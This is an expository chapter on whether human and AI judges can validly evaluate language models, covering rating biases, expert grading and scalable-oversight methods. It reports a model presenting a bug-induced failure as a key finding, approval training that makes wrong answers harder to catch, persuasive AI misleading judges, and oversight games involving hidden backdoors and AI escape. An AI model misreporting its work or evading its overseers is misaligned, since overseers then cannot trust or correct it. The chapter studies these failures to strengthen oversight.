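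The question raters were asked affected their scores here too. Some workers checked for a list of specific errors before giving an overall score, and their scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. Like the rules for difficult translations, the list may have helped people notice problems or led them to count problems they would otherwise have ignored.

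Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't prove that people reward tone. If they do reward it, training a chatbot on such scores will make it more assertive whether or not it becomes more accurate.

### Length and formatting in public rankings

Hosking and colleagues also found that workers gave longer answers higher scores, until the answers became repetitive. This is a concern for public rankings built on votes, such as Chatbot Arena, because models differ in how much they write and how often they use headings, lists and bold type.

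A simple model shows how length can affect such a ranking. Let p be the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

The constant b measures how much voters favour longer answers when quality is equal. The whole second term is the length effect. The numbers below are invented.

| Comparison | Difference in quality | Length effect | A's expected share of votes |
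|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, A longer | 0 | +0.4 | 60% |
| A better, equally long | +0.3 | 0 | 57% |
| A better, B longer | +0.3 | −0.4 | 48% |

In the last row the better model loses, which is another case of lost validity. By the earlier sample size formula, about 3,100 votes would usually be enough to give the worse model a statistically significant win.

The people who run a ranking can estimate b from votes on answers of different lengths, then calculate what the ranking would be if all answers were equally long. They can do the same for headings, lists and other formatting. But this treats everything correlated with length as bias. If one model writes more because it mentions side effects that the other leaves out, the correction takes away credit the first model deserves. The length correction for summaries has the same weakness. GSum lost most of its lead over GLOBAL even though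 its summaries contained more of the facts.

To separate padding from useful detail, researchers could lengthen an answer without adding information, or add headings without changing a word, and see whether people voted differently. If they did, the next step would be to find out why. Voters who enjoy a well-organised page are answering the question they were asked, but those who take length as a sign of careful research, and don't have time to check, are misjudging the answer.

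### Ratings that follow the advertising

People may also judge a model by what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models to work with. Before starting, each person read a page with the model's supposed name, release year and capability scores. A third of them read a true description, another third read a description of a stronger model, and the rest read a description of a weaker one.

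Everyone did three tasks with the model. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the session, they rated how useful and easy to use the model was from 1 to 5, and how intelligent it seemed from 1 to 7.

Before using the model, people who expected a strong one rated it 4.21 for usefulness and ease and 5.46 for intelligence, while those who expected a weak one rated it 3.96 and 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

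Morabito and colleagues then asked what predicted the change in each person's ratings. They measured effects in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the rating.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
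| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in the person's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

They conclude that users were "still rating the pitch, not the product". The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it shows changes in ratings, not final ratings. Suppose two people use the same model and both finally give it the 4.0 it deserves. One had expected 4.5 and the other 3.5, so their ratings changed by −0.5 and +0.5. Their expectations explain the whole difference between those changes, even though both final ratings are correct.

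The measure of quality was also noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about the same as the raters' scores did with each other. Noise in a predictor makes its effect look smaller, so quality could have had more influence than the results show.

The remaining gap between the groups is better evidence, since people who had used the same set of tasks still differed according to the description they had read beforehand. If that gap carries over to other settings, a famous model could get higher ratings than an equally good but obscure one, which would make the ratings less valid. The more likely causes are that participants knew the model's supposed identity and that the questionnaires asked for their impressions instead of a check of the work. Lack of skill doesn't seem to be the cause, because the description affected frequent chatbot users about as much as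 it affected other participants.

Morabito and colleagues think the finding also applies to public leaderboards. But their participants rated one named model, while Chatbot Arena's visitors compare two anonymous ones. Hiding the names should remove most of the effect unless voters recognise a model from its style. Ratings that a company collects inside its own product don't have this protection because the name is visible.

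### Grading work by professional standards

People can still tell AI systems apart when they judge finished work against a definite standard. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the index was released, the best system passed on 2.5%.

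These scores leave plenty of room for improvement. The two-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance in a test of a few hundred projects, but Fable 5's lead is larger. A professional's work is also a suitable standard here because most AI submissions are still worse. If most become better, evaluators will have the same problem as a metric that compares translations with a poor reference.

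The research group Epoch AI graded models on tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about the same background information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

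In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked AI submissions against lists of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and at 100% Epoch would be willing to hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October with 65%. Every submission would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had handed it in.

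*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet these two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had reported a record score of 174 on that index for Fable 5.2 earlier the same month. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task.

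Epoch's graders saw a large difference that its benchmark index did not show. The index may no longer distinguish well between the strongest models, or it may measure other abilities. Hong and colleagues point out that most benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. In the October round, models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement, where a benchmark is least likely to reveal a difference.

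The 17-point gap between the two models is less certain than it may seem, because there were few tasks. If the November round had 11 tasks, like the October one, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 9 points, and 17 points would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 6 and the gap would be clearly significant. Epoch also judged the models by its own standard, and an organisation that cared less about Epoch's style of graphics might rank them differently.

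Unlike people casting ordinary preference votes, Epoch's graders know the work, spend more effort on each answer, and have a list of requirements. These differences address all three possible causes of the earlier failures, but since all three changed together, the results don't show which matters most. Language models seem to lack at least some of these advantages, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

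Epoch also avoids a ceiling on scores by changing the test. Hong and colleagues dropped a task that involved making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

One of the faults they found in October shows why this kind of grading requires expertise. GPT-6 Astra had run a small experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader who knows how such experiments work can trace the finding to the output limit. Someone who reads only the write-up, and has to choose between it and another one, might well prefer it for its surprising result.

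## Whether a weaker judge can evaluate a stronger system

Epoch's graders could trace a misleading finding to a badly chosen output limit because they know how such experiments work. On some tasks there may soon be nobody who knows the work better than the AI system does. Researchers preparing for this study scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise systems on tasks they can't judge reliably unaided. The argument for it goes like this:

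1. AI systems will produce work that people can't judge reliably on their own.
2. Judging work is easier than producing it.
3. Help, including help from other AI systems, lets people judge more than they could alone.
4. So human supervision can keep up with systems that are more able than the supervisors.

People working under time pressure may already be unable to judge answers reliably, as the argument assumes, since training on approval made wrong answers more convincing without making right ones more common. Even if judging work is easier than producing it and help works, people can keep evaluating stronger systems only if help extends their judgement as fast as the systems improve. For example, if people can check work up to difficulty 50 on some scale and help raises their limit to 70, they fall behind again once systems produce work of difficulty 80.

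### Proofs, programs and translations

The claim that judging is easier than producing is most plausible for mathematical proofs. Finding a proof can take years, while a reader only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. If the author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it and reject any step that doesn't follow, including a wrong sign that a person can easily miss in a long calculation. The result then doesn't depend on whether the reader is tired, rushed or easily impressed.

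People still have to check that the formal statement says what they mean. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by exactly 2, but writes "at most 2" by mistake. Every prime then forms a pair with itself, and a trivial proof would pass the checker. But reading one statement carefully is much less work than reading a hundred pages of argument.

Programs are harder to judge than formal proofs. A computer can run the tests, and one failure shows that the program is wrong, but a program that passes may still fail on inputs that weren't tested. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take almost 600 years, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. Even in programming competitions, wrong programs sometimes pass. CodeContests+, a collection of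 competition problems, adds tests to an earlier collection, whose original tests accepted more wrong programs than the expanded set does.

Zouhar and colleagues argue that judging a translation expertly often takes the same skill as translating expertly. Written checks help because they give the judge information that the translator didn't have.

### Research proposals

A research plan is harder still to judge, because nobody knows whether it will work until someone carries it out, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and language models judge plans for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They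 scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Guessing would match about 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
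| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from such cases and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance.

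With 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The human figure is also rough, because different people often scored the two proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues report that agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both. They also found that Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs written for different prompts. On pairs for the same prompt, models tended to reward the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

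All these percentages describe the clearest cases. On an ordinary pair, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. They may still judge well, since one model wrote all the proposals and many may have been similar in quality, which lowers agreement however good the judges are. But nobody carried out the research, so we can't use the benchmark to check whether the 77% were right. A model that was better than the researchers at predicting which projects would succeed might get a low score.

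AI systems do much better at safety research when the goal is measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gave automated researchers ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods the systems found significantly reduced all ten.

People can split a hard question into parts they can judge, which helps if the parts are easier than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some of the parts will be matters of judgement too. For instance, deciding whether a model is secretly working against its developers requires deciding how relevant a particular experiment is. If that decision is wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment may also be wrong. The paper does not settle how often the parts are easier in safety research.

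### Critique, debate and sandwiching

Researchers can use **critique** instead of splitting the question. A model points out possible flaws in a piece of work, and the judge decides whether they are real. A judge might need hours to find the one line of a long program that fails on negative numbers, but only one test to confirm the failure.

In **debate**, two models defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with **consultancy**, in which one model argues for one answer.

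**Sandwiching** is a way to test whether such help works. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. They need the experts' answers to tell whether the help made the non-experts more accurate or only more confident.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two early experiments in which models' critiques helped people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code written by models. The models also invented some problems, so people still had to check the critiques. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote text that was harder to criticise but were also better critics, so critiques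 may become more helpful as the systems that need supervising improve.

Debate had mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges find the right answer, but part of this benefit came from the debaters passing on evidence from the text, which isn't the same as helping a judge evaluate something they can already see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges on mathematics, code, logic and other tasks, and found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy. When the debaters had no hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

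Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline for debate. In many experiments, researchers tell the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts its answer is right only 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge is right 75% of the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy and still be worse than simply trusting the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also reports that many of the errors people made when judging consultants arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

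### People who did worse than the model helping them

In an early sandwiching experiment (Bowman et al., 2022), people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. But this can happen even if the person never evaluates the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answer to everything else, where the model is right 75% of the time. Together they get 82.5%, although the person never caught the model in a mistake. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

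*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in Bowman's data. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly than people who asked once or not at all. Recchia's team then ran an experiment in which the participants' own knowledge would help less. They asked 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's initial answer was right for three-quarters of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

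| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The model helped people a great deal, but they would have done slightly better by always accepting its first answer. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did help when the model's first answer was wrong, and those cases matter most for supervision.

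People sometimes caught the model's mistakes by questioning it. In 72 conversations, the person ended up right although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation.

In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, so letting people look things up was not an obvious remedy.

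### Debates in front of human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and largest of these human experiments, with 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Participants chose a statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. In a debate, each side had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

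| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. But the debate group started below 50%, so people who forgot everything and guessed would also have improved. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people. If so, the 95% confidence interval for 57.6% is about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The 9-point lead over consultancy at the end could also be chance. The experiment is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

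Voting gave the best result, although Carro and colleagues calculated it from the same participants' answers instead of running a separate experiment. Letting people talk to each other after the debate didn't help. Of the people who read a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A supervisor could accept only confident verdicts and send the rest to a better judge, if one is available.

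### When a critic helps

Experiments with AI judges can cover far more cases, and they show more clearly when help fails. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle and a second copy criticise or endorse the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Unlike many earlier debates, this setup did not require either copy to defend an answer it would otherwise reject.

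The judges received a macro-F1 score out of 100, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Hearing a debate instead of only the solver's side raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. It made no measurable difference for the other two.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections rather than just noting them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less themselves after reading a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, especially since the three successful pairs were also the most capable. But the pattern makes sense, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add.

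Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique worked about as well as a full debate and used fewer resources.

A debate can also mislead a weak judge. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges can still be more accurate than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, while human judges reached 70.1%.

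### How oversight changes as the gap widens

These experiments test help at one or a few gaps in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the gap grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat the overseer. From the results, they gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

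chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

O is the overseer's rating in that game and S is the other system's. Engels and colleagues then measured how both rise with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena rating. The table shows their estimates for a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. With that gap, the stronger model would win about 91% of Chatbot Arena votes between the two.

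| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is the highest, but it is almost no supervision because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win.

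In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did. More capable attackers were better at writing programs that worked as the game required, but the flaws they hid were no harder to detect.

The estimates already include help from a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that in an invented game, the overseer's and opponent's ratings both rise point for point with general ability, and overseers have a 300-point advantage over equally able opponents. A single step across a 600-point gap would succeed 15% of the time. Three steps of 200 points would succeed 64% of the time each, or 26% overall. With four equal steps, the overall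 chance would fall to 24% because there are more chances to fail.

The calculation assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely. If one model trains the next to share its blind spots, the true chance could be different. All the players were also language models instructed to deceive or supervise, so the percentages don't predict how well people would do. Still, in all four games the estimated success rate generally fell as the gap widened, which shows that the last step of the argument can fail even when help works.

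### Systems that are good at persuading

Most kinds of help expose the judge to a system that argues well, and that system may argue just as well for a false answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such systems are in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

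AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In a separate experiment on charity donations, the AI's effect was more than three times that of professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

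If human judges are like this, an AI assistant could persuade them of a wrong answer by making many plausible claims. But the persuaders had no opponent, so this experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. Khan and colleagues found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether the consultants were right or wrong. But optimising debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate.

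A limit on length also helps. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and message length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The 100-word limit in Carro's debates may have had a similar effect. The drawback is that an honest system has to fit even a complicated explanation into the same space.

The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later. This matters for elections but hardly at all for supervision, because a rater's verdict enters the training data or the ranking straight away. A more relevant limitation is that the topics were political opinions, which have no right answer. Someone who changes their mind about a policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't measure how often persuasion leads judges to the wrong verdict.

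Giving both sides an equally persuasive system helps only if the truth is easier to defend. Otherwise, the judge will do no better than chance. Carro's debate judges were 57.6% accurate, which suggests at most a modest advantage for the truth, and panels of AI judges sometimes showed the opposite. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that alone held the wrong answer. With three different models, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so variety among the judges seemed to help, although with panels of three this reversal could be due to chance.

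### What a judge's verdicts are worth

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. Developers evaluating a new system often have expert labels for only a few answers and use a cheaper judge for the rest. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much the cheaper judge can add to the expert labels. They wrote about AI judges but note that their results also apply to crowd workers.

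They first showed that a judge can rank systems better than itself in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and developers score other systems by how often they agree with the judge. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. A and the judge are both wrong on the other 15 and therefore agree, so A scores 95. System B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it shares only 5 errors with the judge and scores 85. B is better, but it loses a point for each of the judge's mistakes it avoids, just as a translation can lose points for avoiding a mistake in the reference.

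A judge can agree with experts on most outputs and still rank two systems in the wrong order. If its verdicts match the experts' on 90% of outputs, its average score for a system can still be 10 points too high or too low. That level of agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the two systems are more than 20 points apart.

Developers can correct for such bias. They ask the judge to score many outputs, have experts label a random sample of them, and use the sample to estimate how far off the judge is. Dorner and colleagues' theorem limits how much this can save. It assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the judge's verdicts are also yes or no, and that the corrected estimate is right on average. Let b be the share of outputs that are right, a the share on which judge and experts agree, and ρ the correlation between their verdicts. Then:

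if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

gain ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²) ≤ 2

The gain is the factor by which the judge's verdicts multiply the value of the expert labels. The condition a ≤ b means the judge is no more reliable at judging than the system is at the task.

Suppose experts label 500 answers from a system that is right 90% of the time. Their estimate of its accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the judge agrees with the experts at most 90% of the time, adding even millions of its verdicts can't reduce the standard error below 0.95 points, which is what 1,000 expert labels would give without a judge.

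The real gain is often smaller. A judge who accepts 94% of right answers and catches half of the wrong ones agrees with the experts 89.6% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.19 and the gain is 1.23, so the judge makes 500 expert labels as useful as about 615. Dorner and colleagues tested AI judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on chatbot answers. The possible gain was below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

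The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the system's mistakes, the maximum gain rises to 2/ε. For a system that is wrong 10% of the time and a judge that is wrong 2%, ε is 0.2 and the maximum gain is 10. A program's tests, or a critic that finds real flaws, might achieve this, but a bilingual rater who would have made the same mistakes as the translation system wouldn't.

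The theorem also requires experts who can label the sample correctly. Nobody can label a research proposal correctly until someone has carried out the research.

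## How a failure of human raters could be detected

Researchers caught BLEU's mistakes by comparing its scores with human ratings, and crowd workers' mistakes by comparing their ratings with those of professionals. The best available raters can't be checked against better ones, so researchers need another kind of test. For instance, they can plant errors and see whether the raters find them, or wait for events to show whether the ratings were right.

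### How missed errors reverse a ranking

Suppose system A makes an error in 10% of its outputs and system B in 15%. Raters notice 80% of A's errors, which are clumsy, but only 40% of B's, which read well. They then see errors in 8% of A's outputs and 6% of B's, so B looks better even though it is worse. With 2,000 outputs per system, that difference would be large enough to be statistically significant.

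Let e be the share of a system's outputs that contain an error, and d the share of those errors that raters notice. They see errors in e × d of the outputs. If B makes more errors than A, the ranking reverses when:

d(A) / d(B) > e(B) / e(A)

In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5. If raters missed 60% of both systems' errors, the left side would be 1 and the raters would rank the systems correctly. Missed errors distort a ranking only when raters miss a larger share of one system's errors than of the other's.

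The closer two systems are in quality, the less raters' error detection has to differ between them to reverse their ranking. For example, system A might have an error rate of 10% and system B 11%. If raters notice 80% of A's errors but less than about 73% of B's, they will count fewer errors for B. Training on human approval can produce much larger differences. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, raters caught 59% of the model's wrong answers before such training and 35% afterwards. At those rates, the trained model could give up to two-thirds more wrong answers than before, and raters would still catch fewer of them.

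### Planting errors to measure what raters miss

If researchers know the detection rates, they can correct the distortion by dividing each system's observed error rate by its detection rate. For A, 8% divided by 0.8 is 10%, and for B, 6% divided by 0.4 is 15%. To estimate the detection rates, they can insert errors into correct outputs and count how many the raters mark. Ignoring chance in the observed rates, 100 inserted errors per system would probably put the corrected error rate between 9% and 11% for A and between 12% and 20% for B, which is precise enough to rank the two systems correctly.

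But the planted errors must be as hard to notice as each system's own errors. If researchers planted the same clumsy errors in both systems' outputs, raters might notice 80% of them in each. The corrected error rates would then be 10% for A and 7.5% for B, and B, the worse system, would still look better.

Software engineers have used this method since the 1970s to estimate how many faults remain in a program. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that the method has worked for faults that are easy to find but failed for difficult ones. People who invent errors may not think of kinds that occur naturally.

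An automatic check can catch a much larger share of planted errors than of natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studied a system that turns questions into database queries and holds back doubtful answers. The system held back 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors of the kinds an AI judge was supposed to catch, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. At that rate, it would catch about 44 of 100 wrong answers, and anyone who assumed a detection rate of 80% would estimate that there were only 55.

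Detection also depends on the kind of error. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual mistakes, such as a misstated rule, in engineering solutions without changing any numbers. Each of four AI judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors. An average detection rate over all kinds of error would therefore be misleading when comparing a system that mostly makes conceptual mistakes with one that mostly makes arithmetic slips.

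Planting errors can still expose raters who miss many of them. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal added nine major errors to reports of medical trials and sent the reports to 607 peer reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 to about 3 of the nine errors, depending on the report. *The Peer Review Process* describes a similar experiment from 1998, in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

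Raters also mark errors that don't exist, and the correction has to allow for this. If they see an error in a share s of all outputs and wrongly mark a share f of the faultless ones, then:

e = (s − f) / (d − f)

False alarms can be common. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of language models checked translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The researcher labelled 500 of the passages by hand and found errors in 190. The panel flagged about 287 of the 500, including 97.4% of the passages with errors and about a third of the other 310.

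Planted errors can test raters on material too difficult for them to judge unaided, because whoever planted an error knows where it is. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserts flaws into the designs of published machine learning experiments. Human reviewers first choose the sounder of two designs without knowing which one contains the flaw. They then see the flaw and judge whether it is real and consequential, which guards against planting something harmless. People can't plant kinds of flaws they have never thought of, so the method can't measure how often raters miss errors that nobody involved could recognize.

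### Estimating what two raters both missed

Researchers can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Suppose two raters check the same translations separately. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, and 20 of these errors are found by both. The first rater found 20 of the second's 30 errors, which suggests that this rater finds about two-thirds of all errors. If 40 is two-thirds of the total, there are about 60 errors. The raters found 50 different errors between them, so they both missed about 10.

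Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this argument to the mathematician George Pólya. If there are e errors and the raters find each one with probabilities p and q, they find about a = pe and b = qe errors. If they work independently, they have about c = pqe in common. Therefore:

e ≈ ab / c

Biologists use the same formula to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch, which is why the method is called capture–recapture. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated its use by pairs of software inspectors and got the best results from a version by Chapman that corrects for small samples, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, which gives 59.5 here.

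The estimate is too low if both raters tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the translations also contain 40 mistranslated legal terms that neither rater would recognise. The three counts and the estimate of 60 stay the same, but there are now 100 errors. The estimate is also too low when some errors are only harder to find than others. If each rater finds 70% of 50 easy errors and 10% of 50 hard ones, they find 40 each, with 25 in common, and the formula gives 64 instead of 100.

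In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several versions of the method on real inspections of documents with known defects. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to be useful. For four or more, they recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

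More raters also make it possible to test for shared blind spots. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains, for counts of disease cases, that checking whether two sources are independent always requires at least a third source. But if all the raters lack the same legal knowledge, adding more of them won't reveal the 40 missing terms.

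False marks have the opposite effect. If 10 of each rater's marks are wrong and none of the wrong ones coincide, the real counts are 30, 20 and 20. The formula then gives about 30 errors, half the original estimate. This is a serious problem when raters are careless. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 marks that people had made on texts and judged only 45.3% of them correct. Someone should therefore check the marks before applying the formula, and treat the result as a minimum.

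### Why agreement doesn't prove validity

If two raters find exactly the same 40 errors, the formula estimates a total of 40, which would mean they missed nothing. They may be excellent raters, or they may have had the same training and overlook the errors it didn't cover.

The same problem affects scores. In the table, each rater's score is the sum of the true quality, an error shared by the whole group, and the rater's own error. These three parts are unrelated to each other, and true quality has a variance of 1.

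| | Variance of shared error | Variance of own error | Correlation between two raters | Correlation of one rater with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Group 1's raters agree with each other much more closely but are less accurate. Averaging the scores of 100 raters would raise the correlation with true quality to almost 1 in Group 2, but only to 0.50 in Group 1.

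Agreement between an AI judge and human raters doesn't show that the raters are right either. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes that ambiguous tasks lead people and language models into the same systematic errors. If so, they sometimes agree on wrong answers. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, even the AI-made marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with human marks by only 24%.

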